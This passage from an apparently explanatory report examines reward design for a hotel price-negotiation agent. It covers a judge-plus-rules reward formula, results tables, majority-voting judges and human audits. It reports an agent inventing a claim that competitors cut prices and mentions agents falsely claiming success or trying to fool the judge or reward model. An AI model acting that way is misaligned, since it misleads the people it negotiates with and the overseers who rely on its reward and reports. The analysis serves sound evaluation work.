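R = M · (1 + E/100) if M is positive

R = M · (1 − E/100) if M is negative

If the main score M is 2, the reward is 0 when E is −100 and 4 when E is +100. For a bad reply with an M of −2, the same values of E give −4 and 0. The judge and the rules can therefore cancel or double the main score, but they cannot raise a bad reply's reward above zero or push a good reply's reward below zero. An agent that fools only the judge gains little, although it can still try to fool the trained reward model.

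In practice, the judge can only lower the reward, because its prompt allows only deductions. It deducts 5 points for ignoring an upset manager, 20 for offering services outside the agent's job, and 30 for treating silence as agreement. Any positive value of E would have to come from the rules, which also mostly check for faults.

The formula deducts little for some serious mistakes. If a persuasive reply with M at 2 treats silence as agreement, its reward falls only to 1.4, and training discourages the reply only if that is below the reward expected at that point. When M is 0, deductions have no effect. The judge's prompt also requires a deduction of 0 for a new reply if an earlier turn in the call already deserves a deduction. This avoids punishing the reply for old mistakes, but any new mistakes in it also go unpunished.

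Three experts jointly rated 30 real conversations. They also checked 45 difficult ones in which an earlier model had made mistakes, and counted how often each new model fixed the problem without leaving another:

| Training method | Average rating, 1 to 5 | Conversations with an excellent reply | Difficult cases fixed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 4 of 30 | – |
| DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs | 3.80 | 10 of 30 | 18 of 45 |
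| Group-relative training | 4.30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 45 |
| REPO | 4.63 | 20 of 30 | 34 of 45 |

REPO's lead is clearest in the difficult cases. On excellent replies, it leads group-relative training by seven conversations, which is less than two standard errors if the samples are independent. There is no comparison with a version of REPO that lacks the judge or the rules, so the ratings don't show how much each contributed.

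Zeng and colleagues also tested the agent in 9,653 real customer conversations. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, a rate they describe as comparable to that of human staff. Hotel managers responded to the agent's opening line in 58.86% of calls, up from 46.72%. This is stronger evidence of success than any result with simulated users because real people had money at stake. But the comparison was with an older system that works by classifying the caller's intent. The other trained models didn't meet the company's standards for live use, so the test supports the new system as a whole but can't show that REPO's reward was better than another reward.

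In one sample reply, the agent tells a hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels have already cut their prices. According to its instructions, it knows only the target and current prices, so it had no basis for this claim. Zeng and colleagues list the reply among those that surpassed the human reference answer. A similar claim appears in a preferred answer in the training data, so the reward model may have learned to favour such claims. The judge's list of deductions covers prices, tone and procedure, but not unsupported claims about competitors.

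### More judges, more evidence and human audits

When a judge has to make the decision, developers can take a majority vote among several judges. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of failures and make their mistakes independently. The majority will accept a failure with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If all three make their mistakes on the same conversations, the rate stays at 20%.

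Different language models often make the same mistakes, as the two judges in *MMTutorBench* seemed to. The clearest measured gain comes from asking one judge repeatedly, which raised the F1 score of Deng and colleagues' judge by a few points.

Developers can also give the judge better evidence, such as the final camera images in *RUIBench*, but extra material doesn't always improve its judgments. The task specification helped Advani's judges very little, and the company's policy made Im's newest judge far too strict. If the missing fact is a single database entry, having code look it up is safer than having a judge infer it from a longer prompt.

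Human audits can find problems that nobody has written a rule for. Fliggy's developers noticed that their agent sometimes used internal terms such as "work-order" with hotel managers and added a rule against it. When the agent dealt with only one of several price requests in a call, they added the case to the judge's prompt. The 34 clean fixes in the table are some evidence that this approach works, but they cover kinds of mistake the company already knew about.

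A small audit can find a common mistake. If 5% of the conversations that a judge accepts contain a particular mistake, a random sample of 50 will include at least one example 92% of the time. If only 1% contain it, the chance falls to 39%. The sample should come from the accepted conversations, because those are where false successes are. The audit also has to be repeated during training, since the agent's mistakes change.

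Using a simple classifier to choose the sample can be more efficient than sampling at random, as it was when Advani used a word-frequency filter to find false claims of success. But the classifier will mostly find the faults it was trained to detect, so some of the sample should remain random.

The next table lists the checks available for four common goals. Emotional relief has the fewest, because no program can observe it.

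| Goal | Formal action | Test of the result | What people still need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a price | Offer and acceptance in a fixed format | Payoff calculated from the price and each side's limit | False claims, and promises outside the formal terms |
| Issue a refund | Refund request submitted through the company's system | Final database compared with the expected one | Other acceptable outcomes, and what the agent told the customer |
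| Translate a sentence | Final answer submitted by the student | Comparison with accepted translations, then a new sentence without the tutor's help | Correct translations missing from the list |
| Relieve distress | None | None by code | The person's own ratings before and after the conversation |
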